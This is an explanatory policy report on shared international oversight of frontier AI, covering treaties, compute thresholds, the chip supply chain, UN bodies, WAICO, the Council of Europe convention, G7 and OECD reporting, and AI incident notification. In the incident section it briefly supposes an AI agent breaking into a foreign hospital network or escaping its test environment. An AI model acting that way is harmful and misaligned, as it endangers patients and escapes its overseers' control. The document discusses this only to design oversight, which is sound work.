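# International oversight of advanced AI: treaties, consortia and shared control by states and firms

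## What shared oversight of AI is, and what states and firms bring to it

Shared oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement in which two or more governments hold agreed powers to get information about, check, approve or stop AI development, including development in each other's territory. Requiring companies to report their plans to their own government is ordinary regulation, which becomes shared oversight when a second government has a right to see those reports or send an inspector. Most proposals concentrate on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because their proponents expect the gravest harms there: deliberate misuse, for instance in cyberattacks or biological weapons, and systems that escape their developers' control.

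Some international bodies already hold parts of these powers, but much of shared oversight, including the more ambitious schemes, exists only in drafts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the international proposals that rely on controlling computer hardware and placed them at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide an international AI agreement into rules the parties commit to, an institution that enforces the rules and settles disputes, and technical mechanisms that check compliance. Nuclear agreements have all three parts. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons commit not to acquire them, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna runs the inspections, and seals, cameras and material samples supply the evidence. The division is useful mainly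 because a proposal can be detailed in one part and nearly empty in another. Koopmanschap and Barten cover only the technical part, leaving open who would run the inspections, what finding would trigger a response and how the parties would settle a dispute over it.

### Legal forms

Governments can write down a common rule in several ways, which differ in legal force. A political declaration is a text that governments endorse together, often at a summit. It creates no legal duty, so a government that ignores it risks only its reputation. A memorandum of understanding usually sets out practical cooperation between two governments or agencies, such as who sends which test results to whom. Most memoranda are not legally binding, but this depends more on the wording and the parties' intention than on the title. A treaty binds its parties under international law, whether they call it a treaty,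 a convention, an agreement or a protocol.

A treaty takes effect in stages, which news reports often confuse. By signing, a government normally accepts the text and signals that it intends to ratify. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must also refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. By ratifying, the state later accepts the treaty as binding, usually after a domestic procedure. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must agree. The treaty enters into force when it meets the condition set in its text, commonly a certain number of ratifications, and even then it binds only the states that have ratified or joined it. These stages can be years apart. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and can enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it. The United States and China signed that year but have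 not ratified it, and it has never entered into force.

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes a framework convention as a two-step process in which states first agree on loosely specified duties and later fill them in through protocols. The ozone agreements followed this path, with a general convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which contained the actual limits, two years later. With an AI framework convention, states could join before they agree on numerical limits and could revise those limits without reopening the whole treaty, but the first stage may require little of them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, ends by suggesting a more demanding treaty that would require rigorous oversight of any AI development above a set amount of computation.

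A treaty's duties normally fall on states, and they bind a company only once its own government has put them into domestic law or licence conditions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sorts the duties then emerging for AI companies into four groups: to notify the government before a frontier training run, to describe the security around it, to report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and to share the results of safety tests. These duties rested partly on a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, which shows that a change of government can remove a domestic basis for shared oversight.

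### How developers make a frontier model, and what compute is

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides its development into design, training and enhancement. In design, developers choose the network's structure, the data and how many times the network will process each piece of data. In training, computers run through the data and adjust the weights step by step until the network predicts well. Enhancement covers further rounds of training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or on people's ratings of the model's answers. After enhancement, the model is deployed, and many copies run at once for users.

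All of this takes data, algorithms (the methods written into the code), skilled people and compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models. The unit for counting it is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, in practice a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word fragments in the training data.

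A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 17 trillion word fragments therefore needs about 10^25 FLOP. As Ansari recounts, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and it puts extra duties on the developer. The 10^25 figure is a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a law's or treaty's duties apply. Regulators would rather base duties on what a model can do, but, as Belfield points out, they often learn that only after training, or even after release. They can ask about the amount of computation beforehand.

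FLOP, which measures the size of a computing job, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures the speed of hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agreement can set its threshold in either. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs up to about 10^15 operations per second, and large training runs get perhaps 40% of that. Ten thousand H100s would then reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI used hardware equivalent to roughly 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At the same efficiency, that fleet would need four hours. No company devotes its whole fleet to one run, and about half of OpenAI's compute that year went to serving users. Still, a threshold that covered only a handful of models when legislators chose it can soon cover many more. Ansari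 cites a doubling of frontier training compute about every six months, and criticises the EU threshold for staying fixed.

### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

The case for building oversight on compute comes largely from Sastry and colleagues, who argue that it has three physical properties that data, algorithms and talent lack. Compute is detectable because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Once someone publishes data or an algorithm, however, others can easily copy it, and removing the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed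 to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent is harder still to measure, and a free society has good reasons not to control where researchers work or what they think about.

Unlike chips, trained models are files, so a thief can copy them. Running a copy also takes little compute compared with training the model. Sastry and colleagues therefore want governments to look at how models are developed as well as how they are used.

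They acknowledge several limits to their argument. Specialised models with dangerous abilities may need little compute, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount that a given ability requires. Their focus on deep learning, a compute-hungry branch of AI, also makes their analysis more likely to find compute important. In practice, Ansari found that the EU, US and UK arrangements all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. Compute can in principle be counted, unlike algorithms, but an inspector cannot tell what chips are computing by counting them.

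### What states hold and what firms hold

Governments control the territory where every data centre stands and connects to a power grid. They make the laws that companies must obey, and they can refuse export licences. Their intelligence services can look for undeclared facilities, probably with better means than outside researchers have. Governments also have money, which matters more as costs rise. Belfield expected that frontier training runs would soon cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, more than universities and start-ups could afford.

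Firms hold nearly everything else, including the models, the chip designs, the data centres and the staff who understand them. Staff sometimes exert influence of their own. Sastry and colleagues recall that protests by Google employees led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US defence contract.

Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Google alone owned about a quarter of it at the end of 2025, some 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Together, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. That estimate understates what they can use because it leaves out smuggled chips and computing time rented abroad, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes anywhere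 near closing the gap. On these figures, the US government has legal authority over the owners of most of the world's AI compute, even when their data centers are in other countries.

Companies that develop AI models often don't own the computers they use. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all their compute from cloud companies. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are part of companies that own huge fleets of chips. An inspector who wants to know how Anthropic trained a model may therefore need access to a data centre that belongs to Google or Amazon. Rules would need to cover both data centre operators, who can measure electricity use, and developers, who know what a training run was for.

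### The chip supply chain

AI chip production is more concentrated than AI chip ownership. A design company draws the circuit, and a factory prints it onto silicon wafers using machines that work with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML makes these machines. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked so that data moves quickly. Packaging joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* trace the processors, memory and packaging to the firms below.

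| Step | Dominant firms | Home of the firms |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication of advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung), United States (Micron) |
| Design of leading AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |

Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade. Each of the sensitive goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. He concludes that access to chips could be the reward for joining, with imports open only to states that accept inspection. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, or at least enough of them, would have to consent. Most governments do not recognise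 Taiwan as a state, so it could not simply accede to a United Nations treaty. One precedent for a workaround is that the IAEA has applied safeguards in Taiwan for decades under an agreement that includes the United States.

The list of three memory makers already needs a qualification. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that SK Hynix took 50% of world revenue from high-bandwidth memory in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. The October report also cites unnamed sources who said that the Chinese company CXMT would begin limited production within two months, although only 20 to 30% of its chips were usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was producing in volume, but that Huawei was shipping its own high-bandwidth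 memory without naming the source. A monitoring scheme built on three suppliers would have to account for memory from undisclosed sources.

The location of lithography machines is disputed too. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, which ASML denied (Gore-Langton 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). One machine would not give China a frontier chip industry, but if two friendly parties cannot agree on where such a machine is, tracking is harder than the short list of suppliers suggests.

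A state can also try to use its own law to steer a company in another state. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would further restrict ASML's sales to China of an older type of machine. ASML's finance chief said this would speed up Chinese development of competing technology, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. ASML has an obvious interest in opposing the bill, as it expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China. Its argument still deserves attention, because export controls and shared oversight both depend on the concentration of suppliers, and heavy use of the controls may reduce that concentration. Ansari believes the period in which the concentration makes hardware-based oversight practical is already narrowing, but Koopmanschap and Barten, writing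 in the same year, think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years.

### The coordination problem

Two governments may each prefer a common limit on AI to an unrestrained race, but still refuse to go first, because a government that keeps the limit alone falls behind and gets little safety in return. Companies face the same problem with one another. Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for signatories, including the United States and China, to agree to halt potentially unsafe training together once AI comes too close to escaping human control. Each would then have its own reason to check on the others.

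## Existing international bodies and what they can require

If governments promised to halt dangerous training together, an international body would have to receive their reports, check them and order the halt. Several international bodies already deal with AI. The United Nations has a scientific panel and an annual conference, China has led the creation of an organisation in Shanghai, and the Council of Europe has written a treaty on AI and human rights. The G7 has a code of conduct for companies, and a series of summits has produced declarations. No published text gives any of these bodies the power to send an inspector into a data centre or order a developer to stop a training run. They differ a good deal in membership and in how demanding their commitments are.

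### The UN scientific panel

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) traces the panel to an advisory group that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened in 2023. In 2024 the group recommended a scientific body and a forum for policy discussion, and member states endorsed both in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly created them in August 2025 with Resolution 79/325, which covers only non-military AI.

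The panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions and serve as individual experts, not as government delegates. Guterres proposed the members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. States have no obligations to the panel beyond their ordinary duties as UN members. Neither states nor companies have to give it data, and it may not prescribe policy.

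The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026. It covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, security, human rights and the management of AI systems. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence to act well but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

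The experts finished the report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The UN's climate panel takes more than five years over each full assessment. A short timetable suits a subject that changes every few months, but it leaves little room for original investigation. Access to evidence is a harder problem, because much of the evidence about an unreleased AI model is held by the company that trained it, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without asking the emitters. Without a right to that evidence, the experts depend on published research and on what developers choose to share.

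The UN panel's findings could still inform a future treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone, governments have to review their limits at least every four years on the basis of assessments by expert panels. If states agreed on an AI treaty, it could likewise require them to review its compute threshold on the basis of the UN panel's reports.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day annual meeting. The United Nations describes it as a platform where all governments and other interested groups can share what they have learned and discuss cooperation. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly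 170 states. No other body in this section brings together so many governments. According to Camelli and de Mooij, 118 countries have no part in the older international initiatives on AI governance.

The Dialogue is broad, but its mandate is weak. Its format is non-negotiating, so delegates can compare practices and discuss the panel's evidence but cannot draft a binding text. Camelli and de Mooij add that the UN gave it no new money from the regular budget. The Dialogue relies on voluntary contributions and the support of existing organisations.

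The Geneva meeting ended with general appeals, and no government took on a new duty. Xinhua reported that participants called for an inclusive system of AI governance, a narrower digital divide and a move from abstract ethics to implementation. Guterres said that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust" and put safety first, especially the safety of children.

The delegations' written statements suggest that a negotiation would have been difficult. EJIL: Talk! found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly grounded AI policy in human rights, while the statements from Türkiye, Japan and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Japan is a democracy, so the division was not simply between democracies and other states. Many delegations asked for some coordination of rules but said little about which forum should keep AI development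 from endangering peace or security.

They agreed more readily that every country should have access to AI technology. The priority is understandable, since more than 150 countries have no major computing centre for AI, according to figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cited by Camelli and de Mooij. Access and oversight could support each other if states received chips in return for accepting inspection, as Belfield proposes, but the Dialogue has no chips to offer and no inspectors.

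Before the Geneva meeting, Camelli and de Mooij proposed using the first two Dialogues to prepare a framework text with six annexes. The first annex would set a common method for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds above which developers would have to disclose information. That would be a real step towards shared oversight, but governments would have to negotiate the annexes, and the Dialogue's format does not allow negotiation. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

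### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 at an annual AI conference in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai and committed to the purposes of the UN Charter.

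Besides China, the first signatories were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among the Asian states. Eight more countries signed at the end of July. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) names Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, and *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026) adds Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

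According to Stan's breakdown, the first group did not include the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or any EU member state. WAICO therefore began without the United States, whose companies own most of the world's AI compute, and without the Netherlands, home of the only maker of EUV machines. Many delegations at the conference that week did not sign. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counted official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations.

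The signatories still had to ratify the agreement when headlines in July presented the organisation as already founded. China was the first to do so, in early November. By then WAICO had 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. At the press conference it covered, a foreign ministry spokesman spoke of the work still needed to get the organisation running. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026). Acceptance usually has the same legal effect as ratification.

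The public summaries of the agreement omit details needed to judge how much power WAICO has. 孙 and 周 (2026), also writing for Xinhua, report in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* that the agreement has provisions on the organisation's structure, decision-making procedure and membership. They do not give the voting rule, the names of the organs or the number of ratifications needed for entry into force. They do mention the principle of sovereign equality, which would fit either one vote per state or a consensus rule under which any member can block a decision. It is also unclear how the members will share the costs.

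The planned work is clearer. 孙 and 周 list three tasks: helping developing countries build AI capacity, matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping also used the conference to promise developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

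None of these tasks involves supervising frontier developers. According to 孙 and 周, membership will not affect a state's cooperation with outsiders or place unnecessary limits on its AI development. That wording leaves some room for necessary limits, but the sponsors are plainly reassuring governments that fear restrictions. A government that wants an AI inspectorate would find little of use here, unless the full text contains powers that China has not made public.

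Chinese official accounts present WAICO as correcting unequal representation. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called it a response to the Global South. 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, argues that governance lags behind the technology and that developing countries have far too little say in it. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the AI governance initiative that Xi announced in 2023. He also said that governing AI could not be left to a handful of countries or companies.

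Outside coverage puts more weight on Chinese influence. *29 Nations Join China-Led World AI Cooperation Organization* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes WAICO as a significant step by Beijing towards institutionalising its influence over the rules for new technologies. China Economic Review, drawing on the Chinese magazine Caixin, described a push to shape governance outside the UN system. The two readings are compatible, because WAICO can give poorer countries useful training and a say in AI governance while also spreading Chinese technical standards, and an organisation that supports the UN can still be legally separate from it. A budget, a staff and a first year of decisions would make it easier to judge which purpose dominates.

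### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention sets legal duties for governments. Non-European states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations.

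The convention covers activities across the life of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties must have measures to identify and reduce these risks, to document systems that significantly affect people's rights, and to let those people complain. Each party must also consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but it makes that decision itself. This provision concerns uses of AI, such as a form of surveillance, more than the training of powerful models.

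Article 3, on scope, matters most for frontier AI. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a state can either apply the convention's main obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later. Since private companies develop most frontier models, two parties could regulate these companies very differently and both comply.

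The exemptions narrow the scope further:

- **National security.** A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- **Defence.** Matters of national defence fall outside the convention altogether.
- **Research and development.** Most work on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

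A frontier model in training is almost by definition not yet available for use. If its developer plans a public release, most of the convention will begin to matter only around that time. This gap makes sense in a human rights treaty, whose drafters were thinking mainly of the people on whom governments and companies use AI. In a treaty to prevent loss of control over AI, the same gap would exclude the development stage, when many of the proposed limits would apply.

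The convention sets up a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the states that have joined, which can discuss how to interpret the text and recommend additions. Parties outside the Council of Europe help to pay for it. Every party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public authorities and private companies. These reports cover laws and policies, not particular models, and the conference has no inspectors. Each state must also have at least one domestic oversight body with the independence and resources to do its job. Parties that disagree about the treaty must settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means.

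The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and gained ten signatories that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in 2025. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) are part of a June 2025 proposal for the EU to conclude the convention, which would make it binding on the EU. No signatory had ratified by then, so the convention was not yet in force. Ratifications since then could have brought it into force, but the US signature alone would still place no duties on American companies.

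Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe convention and the WAICO agreement. A state can evidently join both a Western-led process and a Chinese-led one, at least while the two make few conflicting demands.

### The G7 code and the OECD's reporting framework

In 2023, during Japan's presidency, the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the EU set up the Hiroshima AI Process. That October they published a code of conduct for companies and other organisations developing advanced AI. It recommends eleven actions, including testing models before and after release, reporting publicly on their abilities and limits, protecting their weights from theft and sharing information about incidents.

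The G7's code is closer in subject to the oversight of frontier developers than the work of any other body in this section. It covers development as well as use, and it recommends testing by independent outsiders. But the code is voluntary and sets no penalty for developers that ignore it. Companies can follow it without formally joining anything, and governments can implement it in their own ways.

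The G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, to create a reporting framework because a code is hard to assess without reports. The framework opened in February 2025. Companies that take part answer a questionnaire on how they identify and evaluate risks, secure their models, publish information, organise internal governance, mark AI-generated content, fund safety research and serve wider public interests. The OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare developers on the same questions.

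By September 2025 the OECD had analysed reports from 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Japanese telecommunications companies. The companies write the reports at their own expense, and the OECD runs the system. Journalists and regulators can hold a company to what it has publicly reported, but OECD staff do not visit laboratories or test models to check the answers. A company can also withhold sensitive details, and a reckless developer can choose not to report.

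Governments that wanted to make notification mandatory could start from the existing questionnaire, which several large developers have already shown they can answer. A treaty would have to add a duty to reply and a right for someone else to check the answers.

### The AI summits

The AI summits have no permanent membership or founding treaty. A host government chooses the theme, invites the participants, pays for most of the event and negotiates a declaration with whoever is willing to sign. The format is flexible and has led the United States and China to sign the same declaration more than once, but the agenda can change completely from one year to the next.

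At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration warning that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The UK also commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio later joined the journalist Maria Ressa in a message accompanying the UN scientific panel's preliminary report.

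The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the series' strongest language about halting AI work. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. As written, the promise covers training as well as release, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether it has crossed them. The summit gave no government the right to overrule those decisions.

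At the Paris summit in February 2025, the emphasis moved to investment, public benefit and the environment. About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation. Because the statement was a non-binding declaration, the two refusals had little effect on the signatories beyond making support look less united. If it had been a treaty, the world's leading AI power would have been outside it.

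The latest summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including China and the two countries that had refused to sign in Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom. The text supports secure and trustworthy AI and wider access to it, mainly through voluntary cooperation. This broad support is weak evidence that states would accept oversight, because the declaration required little of them. The US delegation, for example, told the same summit that it rejected global governance of AI. Switzerland is due to host the next meeting in 2027.

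### Inspecting a data centre or stopping a training run

A body overseeing frontier training would need rules requiring states or developers to declare large training runs, a right of access to the places where they happen, and a procedure for ordering a halt. The UN panel and the Dialogue have none of these. The G7 code recommends disclosure, and the OECD collects answers, but companies may decline. At the summits, companies promised to stop, but they decide for themselves when the promise applies. The Council of Europe convention requires the states bound by it to report, but the reports cover their laws and measures, and unreleased models are mostly exempt. The official account of WAICO's tasks includes nothing resembling inspection, but any conclusion about its powers is more tentative without its voting rules and list of organs.

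The United States and China also hold talks on AI, and government institutes that test AI models have formed a network, but neither the talks nor the network is an international inspectorate.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It has had these powers since August 2026. Twenty-seven governments thus share an authority that can fine American companies for refusing to cooperate. But the EU's leverage comes from access to its market. The Commission has no right to enter a data centre in Texas, and it has little power over a company that trains a model without offering it in Europe.

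The EU could build this because its members had accepted common laws, a common court and a common market before AI became an issue. None of the six arrangements in the table has these to build on.

| Body | Who belongs | What participants must do | What it may inspect or decide | Who pays | Output by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 individual experts | States and companies have no duty to supply data | Chooses its findings; no inspections | UN support and voluntary contributions | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
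| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all states, companies and other groups | Nothing binding | Discussion only | Voluntary contributions and existing UN support | Geneva meeting, July 2026; general appeals |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, led by China | Full terms not public; official assurance of no "unnecessary" limits | No inspection power in official summaries; voting rule not public | Cost-sharing not public | Signed agreement; Chinese ratification and Russian acceptance |
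| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify, and the EU if it does | Protect rights, manage risks and report on measures | Conference of the Parties interprets and recommends; no inspections | Council of Europe, with contributions from outside parties | Treaty text of 2024; needs five ratifications to enter into force |
| G7 code and OECD framework | G7, the EU and volunteer companies | Voluntary testing, disclosure and reporting | OECD publishes companies' answers; no inspections | OECD; companies pay for their own reports | Code of 2023; 20 company reports analysed by September 2025 |
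| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Political and company pledges | Each government decides whether to endorse; no inspections | Mainly the host | Four declarations; company commitments; scientific report |

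## Incident notification between governments

None of these bodies can require a government to warn another when an AI system goes wrong. Incident notification would fill that gap by making a government that learns of a serious AI accident tell the other governments that the accident might affect. This modest form of shared oversight does not involve foreign inspections of data centres or force developers to stop work, so rivals can agree on it early. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline memorandum in 1963, about six weeks before the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but they have published almost nothing about how it would work.

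### How a notification would work

Suppose a company in one country runs an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, and the agent breaks into a hospital network in another country. One government can warn the other only if the two have already agreed on several points.

Governments that agree to notify each other of AI incidents need to define an incident. The definition can cover only events that caused harm, such as deaths or a disabled power grid, or it can also include events that might have caused harm, such as an agent escaping its test environment. Officials can apply the narrower definition more easily, but the warnings come late. The broader definition catches near misses but produces many trivial reports, and few governments will want to tell a rival about an embarrassing failure that hurt nobody.

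Governments must also decide who reports incidents. They own their nuclear weapons, but a private company usually holds the records of what an AI agent did. A treaty binds the state, so each government has to require its companies to report incidents to it, then pass the important ones on to other governments. If the company's deadline runs from when it discovers the incident and the government's runs from when the company reports it, two short deadlines can add up to a long delay, and neither starts if the company never detects the incident.

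The receiving government needs a named office that is staffed around the clock. In the first hours the developer may not know what its agent has done, so a sensible rule would require a brief alert at once and fuller reports later. The alert could give the time of the incident, the system involved, what it reached and whether it is still running. Technical details are riskier to share, because a description of how an agent entered one network can help attackers as well as defenders of similar networks. A government may well withhold the details that the other government most needs for that reason.

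Once notified, a government can warn its hospitals, cut connections and ask questions. It has no right to see the developer's records or have the agent switched off unless the agreement grants one. A duty to notify also doesn't restrict the agent's use, so a government that reports an accident on time has kept its promise even if the company restarts the same agent the next morning.

### The hotline and the nuclear accident convention

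During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding in Geneva, whose main text is only a few sentences long. They agreed to set up a direct link "for use in time of emergency". Each government would keep its own end working continuously and promptly deliver the other leader's messages to its head of government. The original link had no telephone. The annex describes a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a radio circuit through Tangier, and teleprinters for both alphabets.

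The memorandum does not define an emergency or require either leader to report one. The link was still useful during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when President Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were flying towards a damaged US ship. The two governments accepted a duty to report only in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. They chose the hotline, by then eight years old, as the main route for such urgent messages.

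The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires states to report accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, when the release may cross a border and affect radiological safety in another state. It covers private operators under a state's jurisdiction as well as the state's own facilities. The convention followed the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident publicly two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected fallout. States adopted the convention that September, and it entered into force in October.

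The state concerned must notify countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, and must notify the IAEA too. Article 5 lists the contents of the report:

- the time, the exact location and the nature of the accident
- the facility involved and the assumed or established cause
- the likely course of the accident and the general characteristics of the release
- weather conditions, environmental measurements and protective measures

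The notifying state must send updates and, as far as reasonably practicable, answer requests for more information. Recipients may use the information freely unless the notifying state gave it in confidence. Every party names a contact point that is available at all times.

An AI convention could borrow much from the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, but it could also inherit that treaty's weaknesses. States must report accidents "forthwith", with no deadline in hours, and the state that had the accident makes the first judgement about whether it could affect other countries. Reporting a nuclear weapons accident is optional, and the convention provides no inspectors and no penalty for failing to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from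 an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant there was the source, and no state declared an accident that would explain the release.

Governments can learn of a nuclear accident abroad without being told, because fallout drifts past instruments they control. An AI accident leaves no comparable physical evidence. A hospital may find an intruder in its network without being able to tell that it was an AI agent, let alone whose, and an accident inside a laboratory may leave no trace abroad. Notification of AI incidents would therefore depend even more on the reporting party's candour than notification of nuclear accidents does.

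### The Washington agreement

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). On 21 September Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a hotline or "incident line", Phoenix TV reported in *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

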